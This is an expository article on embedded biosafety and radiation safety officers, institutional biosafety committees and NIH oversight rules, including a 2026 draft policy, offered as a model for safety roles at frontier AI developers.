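# Biosafety and Radiation Safety Officers as Models for AI Safety Roles

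## What a safety officer inside a research organisation is

An embedded safety officer oversees the safety of their own organisation's work under rules written by an outside body. Universities, hospitals, drug companies and government laboratories all employ them. A university that grows dangerous viruses employs a biosafety officer to advise its scientists, inspect their laboratories and report what goes wrong. The officer applies rules that come largely from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. A hospital that treats patients with radioactive material employs a radiation safety officer in a similar role, under rules from a federal regulator.

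A safety officer inside a research organisation has dual accountability. The officer answers to management, which pays the officer's salary, and also to a regulator, a funder or a law that management cannot change.

The comparison with AI arises because many people who work on AI safety are in half of this position. They work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they assess models that their own employer wants to release. The analogy depends on whether anything outside the company also backs them, as NIH backs a biosafety officer.

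Three other kinds of people do similar-looking work. One is the outside inspector, who works for the regulator, visits, and leaves. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that companies should employ their own inspectors as well, drawing on interviews with more than 200 senior executives and with government officials. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug firm, the company's compliance team, usually three people, came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government's inspector came alone once a year, for a day, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Insiders can also do things that an official cannot. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff were writing down "100%" whenever a drug sample tested weak, so he mixed understrength product in with the samples to see who would report it.

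These are anecdotes, mostly from one industry, but they make it plausible that an insider sees more. Braithwaite argued that companies may be more capable than the government of policing themselves, but not more willing. Outside rules are needed because a company left to itself will commonly ignore advice that costs it money beyond the short term.

Reporting is part of an embedded officer's job, whereas a whistleblower takes information outside the organisation, usually against the employer's wishes. The distinction can be unclear, since anyone may report a breach of NIH's rules to NIH, and an officer whose managers suppress a report becomes a whistleblower if he or she then goes outside alone.

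A safety researcher produces knowledge. A virologist who measures how long a virus survives on a steel bench may prevent more infections than any inspector, but has no authority to close the laboratory next door. In AI, "safety" refers to both the researcher's work and the officer's, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Terms from the laboratory

The principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads a research project and is responsible for its conduct. Under NIH's rules, the PI must train the laboratory staff, supervise their safety and correct their errors, even when there is a safety officer. The relationship between the two is awkward because the PI is often more senior and better known. David Gillum, a biosafety officer for 28 years, recalled in *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, a 2023 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that his training covered the politics of the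 job, including the leniency universities often show tenured professors.

A biosafety level (BSL) is one of four grades of laboratory containment, from BSL-1, the lowest, to BSL-4, the highest. Each grade combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. The grade depends on both the microbe and the work being done with it. For example, NIH accepts BSL-2 for growing dengue virus in culture, but recommends stricter containment when researchers put the virus into animals.

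Stop-work authority is the power to halt an activity at once, without first getting a manager's consent. It is less exotic than it sounds. At SLAC, a US accelerator laboratory, every worker has the authority to stop work that threatens imminent danger. What sets a safety officer apart is who can start the work again. The procedure in NIST's *Stop Work* (2024), the policy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal research agency, makes this clear:

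- When an ordinary employee stops their own work, the line manager reviews the concern. If the manager finds no imminent danger, the manager directs the staff to resume. An employee who still disagrees can ask the safety office to inspect.
- When a member of the safety office finds an imminent danger, that person must issue a spoken stop-work order, and line managers must comply. The chief safety officer then either lifts the order or puts it in writing, with the conditions that the unit has to meet before the safety office will consider lifting it.

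In the second case, the manager who wants the work done no longer decides whether it proceeds. But this applies only to imminent danger, which NIST defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before normal procedures can remove it. A leaking gas line fits that definition much better than two years of poor record-keeping.

### Three kinds of outside leverage

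When a safety officer recommends something expensive, management needs a reason to listen. Outside bodies provide that reason in three ways, which differ in whom they bind and what an institution stands to lose.

Under a condition of funding, the outside body pays for research and attaches rules to the money. The NIH Guidelines, which cover research with recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids (roughly, DNA and RNA that people have assembled or manufactured), work this way. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must apply the rules to all its research of that kind, including projects funded by others. If it doesn't, NIH may suspend or end its grants for that kind of research, including grants for other projects, or require its projects to get NIH approval in advance. Gillum's essay points out that institutions that break the rules do not always lose their funding, and a company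 that takes no NIH money can treat the rules as advice. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed biosafety standards for the research group Arb Research in 2023, saw a conflict of interest because the agency that wants the research done also judges whether it is safe.

A licence to possess a material takes effect before any work begins. In the United States, a hospital may hold radioactive by-product material for medical use only under a specific licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that has an agreement with it. Without that licence, the hospital cannot offer treatments that use the material, regardless of who pays for them. This lets the regulator attach requirements about the safety officer to the licence. Except for short temporary cover, the hospital must obtain a licence amendment before it changes radiation safety officers.

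A statute with penalties makes a breach an offence. The main biological example is the US rules on select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list, such as the anthrax bacterium and ricin. Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody may possess a select agent without a certificate of registration unless an exemption applies. These rules therefore include a licence too, so the three kinds of leverage can overlap. Such penalties are rarer in biology than an outsider might expect. Gillum counted five significant US systems for governing biological research and found that only two, the select agent rules and the standard on bloodborne pathogens, carried penalties and procedures for establishing criminal guilt. He classed the other three as funding policies. The government has since replaced some of the policies he counted.

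### Questions to ask of any such role

Two people with the same title can hold very different amounts of power. Six questions bring out the difference:

1. Who appoints the holder, and who can dismiss them?
2. What can the holder stop?
3. To whom must the holder report, inside the organisation and outside it?
4. What qualifications must the holder have?
5. What protects the holder from retaliation?
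6. What does the institution lose if it ignores the holder?

Management nearly always appoints the safety officer, though an outside body may have a say, as with the licence amendment for a radiation safety officer. The outside body has a stronger say for select agents. Each registered institution must name a responsible official, who answers to the government for that work, and the text of the regulation on FindLaw requires federal approval of that person after a security check. Both rules concern appointment, and a rule about who can be forced out of the post would be different and stronger.

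Written rules differ on whether a safety officer has the power to stop work. Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations require a hospital to give its radiation safety officer enough authority to stop unsafe operations. NIH's list of a biosafety officer's duties includes inspection, reporting, emergency planning and advice, but not stopping work. The list is not exhaustive, so a university may add that power. Influence over budgets can matter as much as this authority. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* gives the ability to make or influence budget decisions as an example of the standing a responsible official should have, so that repairs to containment and security systems get done.

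In 1978, new US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules required every laboratory that tests drugs to keep a quality assurance unit, an internal group that checks the work and reports to management. Companies argued that if the FDA read those reports, the units would write for show rather than frankly. The FDA accepted this and decided that its inspectors would not routinely ask for the units' findings. Braithwaite proposed keeping the reports private only as long as management acted on them. An outside body most needs to hear from an insider when management has overruled them, and under this proposal the director of an overruled compliance group would have to tell the regulator or commit a crime by keeping quiet.

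A legal duty to report would also help protect officers. Gillum knew of biosafety officers who would not discuss problems even with others in the profession, some because they feared that bad publicity for their employer would get them fired. An officer with a legal duty to report can at least say they had no choice. This is weaker protection than a law against retaliation, which gives officers a remedy if their employer retaliates, but the two could work together.

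Safety officers' qualifications vary widely, despite the seriousness of the work. A hospital that applies for a radioactive materials licence must submit its radiation safety officer's training and experience to the regulator. Biosafety has no standard degree or fixed entry route, and according to Gillum, its practitioners range from people with a high school education to people with doctorates. Many hold a credential, which is recognition by a professional body rather than legal permission to practise.

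Under all three kinds of leverage, the institution bears the loss, but the person ignoring the officer may be a single scientist who expects never to be caught. Somebody in management therefore has to pass the threat on to scientists in the laboratory. An anonymous specialist told Hadshar that biosafety is not well enough integrated with senior management for this to work reliably, though this is only one person's opinion.

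Answering all six questions would still not establish how much authority an officer has. Gillum learned as a student that the person who may shut a laboratory in theory is not always the person who can do it in practice, and that acting through a committee helps because the decision then does not seem to come from one individual. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) systematically studied this difference between formal and practical authority. She spent two years observing the biosafety officers and the health physicists (the specialists who oversee radioactive material) at a large American research university, and compared them in the 71 laboratories that both groups covered. The two groups had parallel mandates and similar qualifications, and they dealt with the same scientists.

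The health physicists did all the chores themselves, collecting radioactive waste, delivering supplies and checking floors and sinks for contamination at least every two weeks. The biosafety officers did the expert work, such as reviewing research plans, and left the waste to contractors and the laboratories. They saw most laboratories once a year for an inspection, plus a training session. When the university reorganised its safety system and gave scientists managers to complain to, the complaints that reached them were about the biosafety officers. Managers then took much of the control over how the biosafety officers worked. The health physicists kept their independence, although scientists grumbled about them too, in private.

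Huising explains the difference by distinguishing formal authority, the right to give orders, from manifest authority, the capacity to get them obeyed. Both groups had formal authority. The health physicists gained manifest authority by spending time in the laboratories, where they learned how each one ran and could trade favours. The study covers one university and measured complaints and independence rather than accidents, so it cannot show that the physicists' laboratories were safer. Huising reports that the physicists disciplined researchers as well as accommodating them, which counts against the possibility that they avoided complaints simply by being lenient.

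## The institutional biosafety committee

In American biology laboratories, the formal power to approve or refuse an experiment usually belongs to the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) rather than the safety officer. An IBC is a local panel of scientists, safety specialists and outsiders. Every institution that takes NIH money for research on recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids must have one, and its scientists need the committee's approval before starting the riskier experiments of this kind.

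### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University worked out how to insert foreign DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. The work alarmed some of their colleagues and Berg himself. In 1974 he chaired a panel of prominent scientists who warned in the journal *Science* that some of the new molecules could prove hazardous. They worried, for instance, that a bacterium engineered to resist antibiotics might escape. NIH formed an advisory committee on recombinant DNA that year, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

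In 1975 Berg chaired a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where participants sketched a plan for handling the risk. They were mostly senior scientists, with a few lawyers and public officials, although some had wanted to include technicians, custodians and members of the public. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), a magazine investigation, notes that the word "regulation" does not appear in the meeting's official summary. The historian of science Susan Wright later wrote that the goal was essentially self-governance.

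NIH issued its Guidelines in 1976 and required the institutions it funded to set up committees to apply them. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a bill that would instead have given an independent commission power over genetic engineering, but major scientific organisations campaigned to defeat it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a new genetics laboratory, councilmember David Clem objected to relying on "one agency with a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research". Hadshar raised the same conflict of interest 47 years later. Cambridge passed its own regulations, which made the NIH standards compulsory in the city, but few other cities followed.

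### Membership, approvals and reports

Under the current Guidelines, dated April 2024, a committee needs at least five members. Together they must know enough about the technology to judge whether an experiment is safe. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. NIH suggests local health officials, among others, for these seats. Some plant and animal research requires a specialist member, and institutions that do certain higher-risk work must appoint a biosafety officer to the committee. NIH recommends but does not require a member from the laboratory technical staff.

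Members may not review a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in. NIH approves the membership and receives an updated roster every year, with a short biography of each person. Even so, Undark found that the community seats often go to scientists or biosafety experts rather than the sort of person the rule suggests. Companies have asked Gillum, the biosafety officer whose essay appears above, to fill a community seat.

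How much review an experiment needs depends on what the scientists plan to do:

| Requirement before work starts | Example |
|---|---|
| Approval from the NIH director and the committee | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that trait naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control |
| Approval from NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee | Cloning the genes for extremely lethal toxins, such as botulinum toxin |
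| Approval from the committee and any other responsible body | Putting recombinant genes into human research participants |
| Approval from the committee | Modifying microbes that cause human disease; growing more than 10 litres of modified culture |
| None, but the PI must notify the committee when work starts | Growing up to two-thirds of a virus's genome in cultured cells |
| None, and no notice | Using DNA that exactly copies a sequence from a single natural source |

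NIH treats an experiment as started once researchers put the DNA or RNA into an organism, a cell or a virus. When researchers need only notify the committee of an experiment, the committee still reviews it, but the work may be well under way by then.

The PI, the committee and the institution must each report significant problems, breaches of the Guidelines, and significant accidents and illnesses to NIH within 30 days. The committee and the institution need not repeat what the PI has already reported. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed rules, an overt exposure at BSL-2 requires immediate notice, as does an overt or potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

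### One experiment from registration to amendment

Suppose a PI wants to add the gene for a fluorescent protein to dengue virus, so that infected cells glow under the microscope. She first works out which category her experiment belongs to. Because she is modifying a microbe that causes human disease, she needs the committee's approval and must file a signed registration document. It lists the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the host and carrier she will use, the protein she hopes to produce, and the containment she proposes. At Virginia Tech, where the insect geneticist Zach Adelman chaired the committee, research protocols were 50 to 100 pages long.

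The risk assessment starts from the virus's risk group. NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups by how dangerous they are to a healthy adult. Dengue is in Risk Group 2, for agents whose diseases are rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. The PI then considers how much virus she will use, how likely the work is to produce droplets, and whether the added gene could make the virus more dangerous. NIH concedes that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process", which is one reason to have several people do it.

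The committee must make its own assessment rather than accept hers. Adelman assigned each protocol to members who knew the field. If nobody at the university did, he looked for a reviewer at another institution. The members also consider the laboratory, the procedures and the training of the people doing the work. For dengue in cultured cells, they would normally settle on BSL-2. If the PI wanted lower containment than the Guidelines specify, the committee would generally have to ask NIH.

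Universities have some freedom in how they organise the decision. At the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, a new registration for BSL-2 work goes to the full committee, according to the university's *IBC Review Procedures*. Once the members approve the project, they notify the principal investigator, who can then begin.

NIH requires the committee to review ongoing research periodically but does not set an interval. Some committees also inspect laboratories. The University of South Alabama's *IBC Review* lists annual inspections of registered laboratories among the committee's duties. The biosafety officer, where there is one, inspects separately.

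A year later the PI wants to infect mice with her glowing virus. She needs approval first, as she would for any change to the approved research. UMass Dartmouth classes a change as a major amendment if it may significantly increase the risk or require more containment. The full committee must review major amendments. Since animal work with dengue calls for stricter containment, the members would have to reconsider the room as well as the procedure. If a student then pricked a finger with a contaminated needle, the institution would have to tell NIH immediately.

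### How well the committees have worked

The Guidelines require institutions to give committee minutes to anyone who asks. In January 2004 Edward Hammond faxed nearly 400 universities, institutes, government laboratories and companies to request the minutes of their last two committee meetings. Hammond directed the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned for controls on biological weapons.

*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reported that about four in five universities replied, compared with 45% of biotechnology companies. Only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes showing that a committee had reviewed any research.

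A committee may have reviewed work without keeping minutes. Rockefeller University told Field that its committee had reviewed 161 protocols between January 2000 and July 2004, mostly by e-mail, but it supplied only one set of minutes for the whole period. The Medical College of Wisconsin counted 222 protocols and had many approval letters as evidence. NIH officials thought many universities had misunderstood the Guidelines, which do not specify how a committee should meet. Other replies are harder to excuse, such as that of the University of Hawaii at Manoa, whose biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted having written them from memory for Hammond.

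Hammond repeated the exercise in 2006 and requested three years of minutes. *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, in The UCSD Guardian, reported that fewer than 5% of 439 committees provided what the Sunshine Project considered adequate public oversight. Hammond then applied a harder test to the minutes, which he described to Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007). Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, helped develop and present the data.

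They took 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above and searched three public databases for federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory. Then they checked whether each institution's minutes showed the committee reviewing those grants:

| What the minutes showed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Review of every such grant | 2 |
| Review of at least half, but not all | 11 |
| Review of fewer than half | 28 |
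| Review of none | 27 |
| No such grants to look for | 32 |

Hammond told Congress that he could fully verify local oversight in only 2% of cases. This makes the result look worse than it was, because 32 of the institutions had no grants to check. But at 55 of the other 68, or about four in five, the minutes showed review of fewer than half the relevant grants.

Even this figure mixes poor record-keeping with missing reviews. At 73 of the 100 institutions, the minutes did not routinely name the organisms under discussion, despite NIH's instructions. A committee could have reviewed a plague experiment carefully and still left minutes that an outsider could not match to a plague grant. The study is therefore stronger evidence of poor record-keeping than of missing reviews.

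Hammond found clear cases in which committees had not carried out reviews. Utah State University said that its committee had approved at least 48 projects before the committee was organised. At AlphaVax, a North Carolina company with about $42 million in NIH grants, a memo recorded that the committee had "met and reviewed" an amendment on 12 July 2006, but the company conceded that the committee had not met since May 2003. The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for a federal poultry laboratory where scientists were reviving major genes of the 1918 influenza virus, but it had not reviewed those experiments.

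Hammond was a campaigner who chose his examples to make a case. Race's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the abstract of a 2008 talk, called for immediately improving or replacing the system, but her survey data probably overlap with his. Other researchers provide better corroboration, having surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of the committees that responded were breaking NIH's rules by failing to train their members or by approving research without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments reached the committee.

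NIH tended to respond with advice. It sent committees Patterson's *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (2004), a memo on record-keeping, in May 2004, and more guidance in February 2007. Committees at Tulane and Rockefeller began meeting in person after the first memo. Field reported that in almost 30 years the responsible NIH office had cut off funds only once, when a professor took a gene therapy study abroad to avoid review.

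Soon after Adelman joined Virginia Tech's biosafety committee in 2007, NIH decided that the committee was not working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman later became chair while still seeking tenure, which depended on senior colleagues, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their plans were not good enough. Some of those conversations became confrontational. He came to believe that the committees can work if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university.

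More recent evidence is thin. In the autumn of 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. None had sent minutes after six weeks, though four eventually did, and a fifth took nearly five months to say that its minutes were ready. But at the three meetings Undark's reporter observed, the members seemed to be doing their job. At Columbia University, a community member with clinical research expertise questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep them apart. A newer national survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, compares the committees' structure, resources and practices, starting from the premise that there are "vast differences" between them.

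All of these studies looked at whether committees meet, keep records and follow procedure. None measured whether their review prevents accidents.

### What the committee does not see

The Guidelines cover a specific technique, recombinant DNA work. The committee must approve an experiment that adds a gene to a dangerous bacterium, but the Guidelines do not apply to growing the unmodified bacterium. The select agent rules do apply if the bacterium is on the federal list. Many institutions voluntarily have their committees review other hazardous biology as well. In Hammond's sample of 100, 60 committees reviewed both kinds of work, as NIH preferred, while 33 reviewed only recombinant DNA.

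The second gap exists because the Guidelines are enforced through funding. A company that takes no NIH money for this kind of research is mostly free to ignore them, and in 2006 most companies did. Hammond checked 20 leading American biotechnology companies and found that five had committees registered with NIH. Two of the five released their minutes, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city rules required them to. Unregistered companies may still have had internal safety committees, so these figures measure participation in the federal system, not how carefully the companies worked. Under present law, according to *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, the government can only invite privately funded researchers to take part in such oversight.

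To make it easier for companies to follow the Guidelines voluntarily, NIH relaxes its rule on conflicts of interest for them. Their committee members, except the unaffiliated ones, may review a project in which they have a direct financial interest, provided they do not work on it. Without this exception, a small firm whose staff all own shares might struggle to form a committee. But the exception weakens the committee where commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

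More companies have since gained committees, mainly because NIH's rules cover many trials of gene therapies and similar products. A small industry runs committees for them, and in 2022 Undark counted three firms that together ran more than 1,000. One charged about $6,000 a year and paid members around $150 a meeting, while another aimed to review proposals within six business days. Critics point out that a firm with a reputation for refusing approval could lose customers. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra, one of the three firms, replied that its pay does not depend on the decision and that rubber-stamping would damage its reputation.

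Even within its remit, a committee depends on what PIs tell it. The PI first judges which category an experiment belongs to, and exempt work needs no registration. If a PI wrongly decides that a project is exempt, or neglects to register it, the committee has nothing to review. The 2010 finding that institutions had no process for catching unregistered work therefore matters more than the untidy minutes.

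In February 2005, according to Hammond, researchers at the University of Iowa genetically engineered, without permission, the bacteria that cause tularemia. Their changes included introducing antibiotic resistance, which can require the approval of the NIH director. An inspector who visits often might notice such work, but the biosafety officers Huising studied saw most laboratories only once a year.

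NIH depends on the committees in much the same way. Allan Shipp, an official in the responsible NIH office, acknowledged to Field in 2005 that the relationship was largely based on trust. In 2022 another NIH official, Jessica Tucker, told Undark that the agency did not audit committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder". If a researcher doesn't register an experiment, both the committee and NIH may therefore be unaware of it.

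### The case for local review

In 2003, a National Academy of Sciences panel proposed that the committees also be the first to review experiments that someone could misuse for terrorism or war. W. Emmett Barkley, a panel member who directed laboratory safety at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, told Field that the panel chose the committees because they assess research at its earliest stage, when thinking about misuse should begin. He also thought that the committees involve scientists in judging the risks of their own field, and that legal regulation might make them less open. As evidence, he pointed to the safe growth of recombinant DNA research since the 1970s.

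That record is real, but it is hard to know how much credit the committees deserve. Much of the research poses little or no risk, and the field might have stayed fairly safe under a different system. His argument about openness is more persuasive, because a committee depends on what scientists disclose, and they may disclose less to someone who can prosecute them.

Local members also know things that a federal official would struggle to learn, such as whether a laboratory has the space and experience for the work it proposes. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, argues that an institution has its own reasons to want a good committee, because a weak one can lead to many kinds of trouble. In her experience weak programmes are rare, but the surveys suggest that they were more common than that, at least up to 2010.

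Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of US biosafety policy, served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and says it functions well. But he objects to a system in which each institution judges research it stands to benefit from, under rules that nobody monitors or enforces. He wants binding law and an independent agency other than NIH.

Local expertise can be combined with outside enforcement, as Boston has tried to do. Research at BSL-3 or BSL-4 there needs approval from both the institution's own committee and an independent committee that the city's public health commission convenes. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the city's rules do not necessarily make anyone safer and that the delays can frustrate scientists. A city official replied that frequent local inspections provide assurance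 that federal oversight alone cannot.

### Public minutes and the draft policy of 2026

On 28 March 2025 NIH announced that institutions would have to publish their committees' approved minutes, starting with meetings held in June 2025. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) was one of many notices that told researchers about the change. Hammond had needed faxes, reminders and complaints to NIH to find out whether some committees ever met. Members of the public can now check a website, where missing minutes may indicate that a committee has not met. Institutions may still remove sensitive details, and Rebecca Moritz, then president-elect of ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association, has warned that openness can put security, intellectual property or individual researchers at risk.

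NIH went much further on 19 August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft Biosafety Policy that would replace the Guidelines. Most of the rules around the committee would change, but its composition would stay nearly the same, with at least five members, two of them unaffiliated.

The policy would cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins or prions. This would close much of the gap left by the focus on recombinant DNA. The policy would apply to any institution that receives NIH funding, whereas the present rules apply only if NIH supports the institution's recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research. Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered. Companies without NIH funding would remain outside the policy, and NIH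 could still only encourage them to follow it.

Each institution would have to submit a written assurance, in which an authorised representative promises that the institution will comply and sets out who is responsible for what. NIH would have to approve the assurance before any research under the policy could begin. The assurance would last up to four years, and NIH could later restrict or withdraw its approval. This would add something like a licence to the existing condition of funding, because NIH would make a decision before the work starts as well as after a breach.

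**Delegated review.** The full committee must currently approve research. The draft would let one member or a small group approve lower-risk work, such as experiments with unmodified Risk Group 2 microbes, and report it to the next full meeting. This would legalize some shortcuts that surveys once recorded as violations. Committees would probably need the relief, because many more experiments would be in scope, but a single colleague could then approve a PI's project. All approvals would expire after three years at most.

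NIH would also change the list of experiments that it must approve itself. The new list would focus on emerging, novel or animal-borne agents that have no established containment level, and first requests to lower containment for the most dangerous microbes. The transfer of drug resistance, which currently requires the director's approval, does not appear on the new list.

Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as they became aware of them, and send a full report within 30 days. Serious incidents would include any confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, any release that could endanger the community, any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, and breaches such as starting work without the committee's approval. Institutions would report less serious incidents only to the committee.

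Institutions would have to publish the final reports of both kinds, along with any NIH response, and keep them online for at least five years. Today members of the public must request such reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Publication would let outsiders compare institutions, although one that reports honestly may look more dangerous than one that hides its accidents.

**Near misses.** The draft partly addresses that problem by proposing a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, to which institutions could send confidential reports of near misses and procedural failures. The centre would remove identifying details and study the patterns. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions if the incident caused no infection or release into the environment. The FDA leaves quality assurance units' reports unread for similar reasons. Since any incident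 at BSL-3 or BSL-4 would already require a public report, the centre's reports might come mostly from laboratories at lower levels.

The draft does less to reduce the committee's dependence on PIs, who would still make the first risk assessment and submit their own protocols. NIH's list of its own duties does not include routine audits of committees. The biosafety officer's inspections would remain the main independent check on whether the laboratory is doing what the committee approved.

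Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so no earlier than April 2027. The 2024 Guidelines apply until the policy takes effect.

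## The biosafety officer

A biosafety committee works mostly from documents. The biosafety officer, formally called the Biological Safety Officer in the NIH Guidelines, goes into the laboratory and checks whether people are following those documents.

### Duties under the NIH Guidelines

NIH gives the officer five duties, and institutions may add others:

- Inspect laboratories periodically to make sure that staff follow safety standards rigorously.
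- Report significant problems, breaches of the Guidelines, and significant accidents and illnesses to the committee and the institution, unless the PI has already reported them.
- Develop emergency plans for spills and contaminated staff, and investigate laboratory accidents.
- Advise on laboratory security.
- Give PIs and the committee technical advice on safe research procedures.

None of these duties involves giving a scientist an order, which fits NIH's early idea of the job. Its 1979 *Laboratory Safety Monograph*, quoted in Gillum's essay, defined the officer's "principal function" as advising PIs, the committee and laboratory workers. The current Guidelines still refer readers to the monograph for more on the officer's duties.

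The biosafety officer has to report significant problems only to the committee and the institution, whereas principal investigators must also report them to NIH. The officer therefore has no duty to tell the funder about a violation that the scientist responsible must report personally. The officer may still write to NIH, but can't say that the rules required it. An officer who sits on the committee shares its duty to report, but only as one of five or more members.

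### When an institution must appoint one

Many institutions that do genetic engineering have no obligation to employ a biosafety officer. Under the current Guidelines, an appointment is compulsory if the institution does any of the following with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids:

- research at BSL-3 or BSL-4
- research or production with more than 10 litres of culture
- research on organisms with a gene drive, a genetic element that biases inheritance in its own favour and so becomes more common in a population with each generation

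The officer must then also be a member of the committee.

Since 30 September 2024, institutions doing gene drive research have also had to appoint a biosafety officer (NIH, 2024). Because this research needs at least BSL-2, some commenters on the proposal thought that all BSL-2 work would now require an officer, but NIH clarified that it would not. A university whose riskiest project is the glowing dengue virus described earlier, in cultured cells at BSL-2, does not need an officer. If the PI moved on to mice and the committee set that work at BSL-3, the university would have to appoint one.

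Middle Tennessee State University's draft biosafety manual (2025) makes the biosafety officer the "chief administrative officer" of the biological safety programme and lists the officer's duties, but also states that the university currently has no such officer. This is not a breach if the university does none of the work that requires an officer, but it leaves unclear who carries out the inspections.

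The draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would change both the rule and the duties:

| | Guidelines in force | Draft policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that requires an officer | Recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research at BSL-3 or BSL-4, above 10 litres, or with gene drives | Any covered research at BSL-3 or BSL-4, or with gene drives |
| If there is no officer | No substitute named | Another official must take on the duties |
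| Inspections | Laboratory standards | Laboratory standards, containment equipment, and the conditions the committee attached to its approval |
| Reports to the committee and institution | Not needed if the PI has already reported | Needed in every case |
| Accidents | Plan for emergencies and investigate | Respond and investigate |
| Laboratory security | Advise | Not listed |

The draft covers natural microbes that cause human disease, so a university that grows unmodified tuberculosis bacteria at BSL-3 would now need an officer. Growing large volumes of a harmless modified yeast would no longer be enough to require one.

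The requirement for a substitute could matter more than either change, because every covered institution would need someone to inspect and report. But the draft would let the institution choose any official, and its paragraphs on the officer set no minimum for training or hours. The duties could go to a safety manager who already has a full workload.

### What the rules leave out

If an officer finds researchers handling a virus on an open bench when the committee required a safety cabinet, the officer can tell the PI, who must correct the error. If the PI refuses, the officer can report the breach to the committee and the institution. They then decide whether to stop the work, unless the institution has given the officer authority to stop it, which is not among the duties NIH lists.

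NIH's section on the officer also provides no protected reporting line, such as a right to bypass a manager and report to the university's president, and it does not stop an institution from dismissing an officer whose reports are unwelcome. The institution must name its officer in the committee roster it sends to NIH each year, so NIH could notice a new name, but the institution need not explain the change. The rules that officers apply give them no protection, though they may have some under employment law or university policy, as other employees do.

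The draft policy's paragraphs on the officer add none of these protections. They would allow the committee to delegate its periodic reviews of approved research to the officer, and the officer to submit the committee's requests to NIH for lower containment.

At a meeting that NIH (2026) held with members of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), someone suggested giving biosafety officers greater power and autonomy as an alternative to requiring NIH approval for certain experiments. This would strengthen officers in relation to NIH by moving some decisions from the funder to the campus. However, it would not help an officer whose own managers disagree with the decision, and it would remove an outside body that could support the officer.

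Universities can fill these gaps in their own charters and procedures, but some of those documents put another person between the officer and a decision. An inspection policy at Harvard Medical School that appears to date from 2011 requires an inspection of each registered BSL-2 laboratory every calendar year. Officers report their completed inspection dates every month, along with any significant or chronic safety problems. The director of the school's microbiological safety committee reviews these reports and may, "if necessary", raise them with the chair or the full committee. Officers therefore have a regular written channel, but the director decides which findings go further. An officer with a seat on the committee could presumably raise a problem there even if the director did not.

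At UNT Health, a health sciences university in Fort Worth, Texas, the biosafety committee's charter lets it advise the vice president for research on policy for protecting staff from biological materials and recommend guidelines on procedures and facilities. NIH's rules still require the committee's approval for certain experiments. But an officer who wanted a stricter campus-wide rule would first have to persuade the committee and then rely on an executive whose main job is research.

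### Twenty-eight years in the job

The written duties describe little of what an officer does all day. Gillum describes a career of explosions, fires, needlesticks and missing inventory, and argues that most of what he knows came from dealing with them. He borrows the philosopher Michael Polanyi's distinction between explicit knowledge, which one person can explain to another, and tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. The rules are explicit knowledge, but knowing how to apply them in a particular building, to particular people, is mostly tacit.

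In late December 2009, when Gillum was the biological and chemical safety officer at the University of New Hampshire, doctors diagnosed a 24-year-old local woman with gastrointestinal anthrax. The university kept anthrax for research, and the federal select agent programme wanted to know whether anyone had tampered with it. Gillum and the campus veterinarian went to the deserted laboratory, put on respirators and gloves, checked every vial, and found none missing.

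Investigators later traced the infection to a drum circle in the campus ministry building. Some of the drums had imported, untreated hides, and the drumming had apparently thrown anthrax spores into the air. Worried drum owners around town wanted to get rid of their instruments, and the university asked Gillum's team to take them. His hazardous waste facility was too small, and he had no regulation to follow for collecting the drums. Within 48 hours, he and the facilities department had put up a metal fence in a car park, and people drove up and threw their drums over it, often wrapped in rubbish bags.

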